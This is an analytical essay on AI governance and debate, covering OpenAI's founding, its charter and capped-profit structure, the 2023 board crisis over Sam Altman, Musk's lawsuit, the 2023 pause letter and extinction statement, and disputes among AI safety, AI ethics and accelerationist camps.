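OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 and said that a nonprofit could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers committed $1 billion, though Musk, the best known of them, eventually gave $38 million. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and encouraged researchers to publish their work. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told a magazine that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could restrain any one bad actor.

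Scott Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex that OpenAI's openness could backfire. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed in private. He wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

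The founders soon worried that one of them might gain too much power. By mid-2017, Sutskever thought that AGI might require up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders expected donors to give far less than that, so they discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control, though he said he would soon give up that control. In September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and said that his stated reasons kept changing. Musk broke off the talks. He later argued that OpenAI's only hope of matching Google was to attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and he left the board in February 2018.

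### The charter and the capped profit

Two months later OpenAI published a charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

The promise addresses the same problem as the race avoidance principle from Asilomar. Once a laboratory joins its rival, neither has a reason to skip safety tests in order to win. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and people who have spent years trying to win are unlikely to decide that a rival deserves to win instead. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This meant OpenAI had to keep racing until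 it decided to join a rival.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, to raise the billions of dollars it now expected to need (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company reaches, in which case most of the gains would go to the nonprofit.

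Investors and employees signed agreements that the charter came before their financial returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time, three and a half years before it released ChatGPT, and said that it could do the most good by developing technology rather than commercial products.

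### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Open Philanthropy had joined this arrangement early. OpenAI asked it for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, described in its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

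The case for the grant rested mainly on this influence. Open Philanthropy thought its AI work would matter most if transformative AI came within twenty years. In that case, a leading AI laboratory would probably shape events far more than any group that only studied the risks.

At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This frank disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading laboratories, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

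Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI could not have needed the money much and was really getting an endorsement from people who cared about safety. He was probably right about the endorsement, but OpenAI needed the money more than its $1 billion in pledges suggested, since the grant was almost as large as Musk's total donations.

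There is little evidence of what the seat achieved. In September 2017 Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported Altman as saying that the plan for a company had "irked" Karnofsky, who might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This account is second-hand, and OpenAI set up its company anyway while Karnofsky was on the board. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found the rival company Anthropic.

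### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large donor to her research centre. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the British board of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

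Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in 2023, which gave him the opportunity. Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

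The independent directors asked Sutskever to put his complaints in writing, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent the memo in a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports three more departures, including the director of research.

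On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance, or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors pressed the directors to reverse it. That day or the next, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and letting Anthropic's leaders run both, but the idea was dropped almost immediately.

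Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at the company. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power.

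On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

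The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, with a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### Did effective altruists remove Altman because they feared AI?

Within days of Altman's dismissal, many people in Silicon Valley had decided that effective altruists were responsible. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of OpenAI's first investors, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism for endangering the benefits of AI. This explanation was plausible because two of the four directors who voted Altman out had ties to the movement, and Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point he supported asking her to leave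 the board.

Toner also made a remark that became notorious. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would say that, but OpenAI had told its investors much the same thing. In 2019 it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

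The merger talks are the most suspicious part, since Karnofsky had ties to both Toner's former employer and Anthropic's founders. OpenAI's lawyer went through these connections when she questioned Sutskever. He recalled that Toner had been the most supportive of a merger, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner's public reply that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. But the talks took place after the dismissal, when the board was looking for new leaders, so they are weak evidence of why it dismissed Altman.

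The evidence about the dismissal mostly concerns Altman's honesty. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. She had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

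People outside effective altruism made the same complaints. Sutskever started the process, and Murati provided most or all of the screenshots for his memo. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, said the whole board had been extremely concerned that nobody had told them about the release. Sutskever's testimony deserves particular weight because it ran against his interests. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

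Altman denied deceiving the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". Some of the evidence against him was weak. Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati and had never spoken to several people whose experiences he described. He accused Altman of misleading Murati about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but admitted under questioning that he had known this only second-hand and did not know whether the review had taken place.

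The new board's investigation also counts against the popular account. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. However, the new directors had chosen the firm and had reason to want the matter closed, and OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis told the court that this secrecy worried her more than anything else in the affair (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). But Shear, who had warned that AI might destroy humanity, also said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

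The popular account is therefore mostly wrong about the motive, though fear of AI still mattered in the background. McCauley said that the board doubted its control over the company when the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. Directors who expect their company to build something that could kill everyone will tolerate less evasion from its chief executive.

### Musk's lawsuit

Much of this testimony exists because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity he had paid for into a business that enriched its insiders. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be shut down. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted to control a for-profit company himself, which the emails from 2017 support, and that he was now trying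 to hurt a competitor of his own AI business.

Musk's paid expert, the law professor David Schizer, testified that the nonprofit had given up a great deal of value in the 2023 Microsoft deal and again in a 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said that it could have had more. The lawyer's question did not address his complaint, which was about the price the nonprofit had accepted.

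On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that they thought he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict cleared OpenAI of liability to Musk, but the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a charity.

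### What the nonprofit still controls

The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a social purpose as well as its shareholders, and it no longer capped investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

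The foundation formally has a lot of control over the company, including the power to dismiss its directors. However, Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, so they would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The foundation also had no executive director by mid-2026. Because its fortune is in OpenAI shares, delaying a dangerous product could cost it billions of dollars. The 2019 rules were meant to prevent this kind of conflict by keeping directors with a financial stake out of such decisions.

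OpenAI has also loosened its written commitments. According to Euronews (2026), the principles it published in April 2026 leave out the promise to assist a safer rival, though the old charter remained on its website. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, noted that the word "safely" had also been removed from the mission statement. The omission of the promise matters more, because the promise was a specific commitment and the charter's one-sentence mission never contained the word "safely".

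### Two lessons

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had once hoped OpenAI's structure would let it resist investors. They now thought that no company could reliably govern itself under pressure to make a profit, and that governments would have to regulate AI. The events of November 2023 give them considerable support. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and investors and employees had agreed in writing that the mission came first. But the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the staff and Microsoft were ready to leave with him. Altman told the court that he had helped to found OpenAI partly because nobody should control AGI alone, yet its board could not remove him.

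The directors also made their own position worse. They did not explain the dismissal to the staff, even after the revolt began. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, but she testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board might have kept some of the staff if it had published its evidence on the first day and had a successor ready. One failure by an inexperienced board does not show that every charitable board would lose.

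Khosla and other investors drew the opposite lesson, that people with strong beliefs about AI should not govern companies. Toner's remark shows why this worried them, since a director who thinks a company might end the world can accept losses that would horrify its shareholders and employees, and may be wrong about the danger. But OpenAI's founders also had strong beliefs about AI, and they had set up the board so that it could put the mission before profit. The directors' stated complaints were also ordinary. Schizer testified that no nonprofit board should accept unreliable information from its chief executive, whatever the organisation does.

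Removing such people also has drawbacks. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 the company disbanded her team and the team that studied how to control superintelligent systems. Campbell could have looked for another job at OpenAI, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. She told the court that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

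## The 2023 open letters and the dispute with AI ethics researchers

Eight months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The institute now wanted to slow part of AI research, although Russell and Tegmark had said in 2015 that this was not their goal. Some of the angriest replies came from AI ethics researchers, who distrusted AI companies at least as much as the institute did.

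### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked them to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind, so the pause had to include all the main developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium.

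During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people.

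More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter became public, among them Musk, Bengio and Russell, and the total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and reports that the institute then began to verify names. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be ready to enforce it with air strikes on data centres.

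No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company kept working on its existing models. Musk launched his own AI company in July. Even a willing laboratory would have struggled to comply, because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, made this objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not have checked whether a rival's model was more powerful.

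On 30 May Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, who had left Google that month so he could speak freely about the dangers. Amodei and Bengio also signed.

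Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter. The May statement was easier for them to sign because it called for no specific action and gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. Some critics suspected marketing, since warning that a product might cause extinction implies that it is very powerful. That may explain why some executives signed, but it does not explain why Hinton, who had given up his job, or Bengio, a university professor, did. The statement is also much better evidence of what its signatories feared than the 2015 open letter, which did not mention extinction.

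### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The first work cited in the pause letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. They warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from their training text. They compared such a model to a parrot because it strings words together by probability, and they worried that people would mistake its fluent output for understanding. Gebru and Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, lost their jobs in the dispute that followed.

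The institute cited the paper as evidence that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The paper had argued that large models were risky, but also that people were wrong to see intelligence in them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, and had made similar ones themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter ignored harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

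Their second objection was to how the letter described machines. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust a system's output too readily and shifts responsibility from the company to the product. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build. In their view, the race was a set of business decisions that laws could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work the companies use, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

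A footnote in the letter lists eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society has halted. Gebru and her co-authors pointed out that eugenics had caused actual harm, not just potential harm.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell went too far when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI. The letter warned of propaganda, objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", and asked for liability for harm caused by AI, though it named no group of people whom AI had already hurt. Their dismissal of human-competitive intelligence as hype has held up poorly, since AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad two years later. But their complaints about companies do not depend on AI being weak, because a company that takes artists' work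 without paying gains more power over those artists as its systems improve.

Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer. But Buterin's cryptocurrency donation that year was worth far more, so the institute did not need Musk's money to survive.

### Gebru's charge that safety money fed the race

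Gebru had made a broader accusation four months earlier in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), arguing that effective altruists were driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of preventing harm. The essay appeared on 30 November, nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In Gebru's account, effective altruists concluded that AGI was probably inevitable and that someone had to make it benevolent. Billionaires who shared this aim, or said they did, then funded laboratories, research institutes and university courses. OpenAI, which had set out to build "beneficial" AGI, released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies hurried to build larger ones. Competition then weakened what safeguards there were. OpenAI had banned users from sharing realistic faces made with its image generator,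 but lifted the ban after newer companies like Stability AI called such measures paternalistic. Gebru also noted that Anthropic had raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from donors linked to effective altruism, and that the FTX Future Fund was offering $100,000 in prizes at a safety workshop, more than she had seen in any academic field.

She contrasted all this with Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built language technology to help revive te reo Māori. It licenses its data on the principle of guardianship, so that Māori benefit first from anything made with the data.

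The charge is strongest against OpenAI, whose charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge, and which received $30 million and an endorsement from Open Philanthropy. It is weaker as an account of the whole race. Gebru counted Peter Thiel and Musk among the movement's billionaires, though neither gives as effective altruists recommend. Two of her main examples of harmful systems were Stability AI's image generator and Meta's Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days because it wrote scientific-sounding articles praising suicide and antisemitism. Effective altruists founded neither company. Google, Meta and Microsoft had commercial reasons to build large models and far more money than any charity. People worried about safety probably made the race start sooner, but it is hard to believe there would have been no race without them.

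Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to respond. One proposed a database of misinformation about the movement in major news outlets. Another warned that this would waste time and put off thoughtful people. A third thought Gebru was wrong to say that donors' financial interests had captured safety research, but said the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she described.

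### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out a fuller theory in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Torres was once a longtermist but came to think the view dangerous. The paper begins by arguing that engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner for safety because they know what it is for, whereas AGI has no agreed definition and no list of tests could be complete for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations nevertheless treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

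They answer that the goal comes from seven related ideologies, whose initials form the acronym. The beliefs in the table mostly follow the short definitions that Brennan gives in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* before criticising the idea.

| Ideology | Main belief | People or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to live far longer and to enhance their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
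| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of "posthuman" minds | The Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better | Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong |
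| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill |

In the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. According to Jaiswal (2025), whose summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* has the same title as the paper, they distinguish two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to stop people they considered unfit from passing on their genes, a process that would take generations. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters deny any connection with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this and offer the seven ideologies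 as examples of the second.

Their clearest historical evidence concerns Julian Huxley, the biologist who developed transhumanism. In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia, an organisation that published an online guide to the paper, says the difference between the waves is that modern transhumanists want people to choose enhancement rather than have the state impose it.

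The groups that link Huxley to effective altruism had members in common. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and then wrote some of the founding papers on existential risk. Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' online discussions before he founded the rationalist community. Critics also cite a message Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for it in 2023.

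Gebru and Torres also find that all seven ideologies promise a technological utopia and warn of an apocalypse. Both ideas make AGI look like the most important project in history. Fear of the apocalypse has not stopped believers from building AGI, and has given some of them a reason to build it first. Gebru and Torres conclude that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while words such as "safety" help companies escape accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test.

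### One tradition or several?

The obvious objection is that an idea's ancestry does not make it wrong. Huxley helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, and few people think this discredits wildlife conservation. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who created much of modern statistics, and AI ethics researchers use their methods to measure bias. To discredit longtermism by its origins, a critic has to show that something objectionable survives in what longtermists believe or do now. Bostrom's 1996 message is evidence about one influential man at that time, but a poor guide to the beliefs of thousands of people who joined a charity movement decades later.

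Ozy Brennan, who defends effective altruism, mainly objects that the label groups people who reject each other's views under one creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists accept the argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space.

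Brennan grants that the label has some use. To a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would look very similar, because both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. An outsider needs to know this to follow their quarrel. Andreessen even accepted the name, and Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that his Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList".

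Brennan also thinks that much of what alarms Torres is ordinary moral philosophy. Philosophers invent repugnant cases to test principles, and when an argument implies that a tiny chance of saving the future justifies killing people, longtermists treat this as a paradox to escape. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years. Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force for which Torres criticises Yudkowsky.

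This last point shows that the TESCREAL label is a poor predictor of a person's views on AI policy. Someone whom Gebru and Torres would call a TESCREAList may hold any of the three main positions in that debate: banning AGI, building it carefully, or building it as fast as possible.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a better criticism because it does not rely on ancestry. In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risk so broadly that a permanent failure to reach technological maturity counted as one. A future in which people live sustainably and fairly but never make great technological progress therefore falls into the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who rejects that ranking has reason to be wary of the concept, even if they fear extinction too. Grba also grants that views vary within both effective altruism and existential risk research.

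### What counts as safety

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) continues this line of work, developing the complaint that the race was never preordained. It analyses two essays on AGI, one of which presents history as a series of ages leading up to AGI. This framing makes the choices of particular firms and investors look like the next step in human progress, and opponents appear to be resisting history itself.

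For *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers and overtook ethics research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Silva also examined the safety frameworks in which companies say when they will hold back a model. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only those of NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination.

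Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva assigned each paper to one category, and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misuse, misalignment and catastrophe. A paper about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The finding about company frameworks does not have this problem, and it matters more because the frameworks determine which tests a model must pass before release. A model that treats Black patients worse than white ones would not trigger most of these frameworks. But neither finding shows whether this gap comes from eugenics. Engineers who had never heard of Huxley might also leave out race if their employers and funders asked them only about weapons and loss of control.

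### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI ethics researchers' most common complaint since 2023 has been that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people AI is already hurting. Some supporters of the open letters gave them grounds for this complaint. Silva quotes Tegmark, who was asked about biometric surveillance in 2023 and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

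In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings about existential risk draw public concern away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants then reported how much various risks worried them.

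The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

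This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a frightening headline drives other worries out of a reader's mind. But the critics were mostly concerned about people who have to choose between problems, and the experiments did not test funders, researchers or legislators. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything, but a foundation that gives $1 million to alignment research cannot also give it to a group that audits hiring software, and a legislature has time for only a few bills. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading some headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage.

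The record for those groups is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount by about two-thirds. Ethics groups might still have received more attention and funding if nobody had mentioned extinction.

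The extinction message may have been too unpopular to distract many people for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

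Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. All four work for campaign or policy groups and want results they can use. They worry about extinction themselves, but recommend talking about jobs and children because public anger about these could produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners take this advice, they will publicize present harms to try to prevent extinction, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics feared. Parents and workers might still object if the resulting laws did more about superintelligence than about chatbots and layoffs.

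### Two fields that seldom write together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far apart the two research communities are. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the smaller set.

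They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both fields' percentages but is counted only once in the total. For every such collaboration there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83 percent, stayed within one field. If people in two groups of similar size chose partners at random, around 50 percent of collaborations would stay within a group.

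The few links between the fields depend on a small number of people. Five percent of the papers account for more than 85 percent of them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7 percent.

The division is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords. The calculation above has no category for these authors, so it must have either left them out or put each of them on one side. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears.

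Scientists usually write with people who share their methods, so separate networks do not prove hostility. Roytburg and Miller did not compare this gap with the one between other fields, such as computer vision and robotics. Their map shows who works together, not whether one field takes money or attention from the other. It does suggest that the separation has a practical drawback. Safety researchers who study how to see inside a model and ethics researchers who want companies to explain automated decisions face much the same technical problem, but few of them work on it together.

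### Accelerationism

While these two groups argued about which dangers mattered most, a third group, the accelerationists, attacked both for warning of danger at all. Accelerationists think that AI should advance as fast as possible and that calls for caution do more harm than good. Some call their position "effective accelerationism", a play on "effective altruism". The best-known statement of the view is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published in October 2023. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in technology companies, so he stands to gain if governments don't regulate them.

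*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his central moral claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". *Deep Hype* treats his argument as longtermist, but the deaths he mentions would happen soon, to people now alive.

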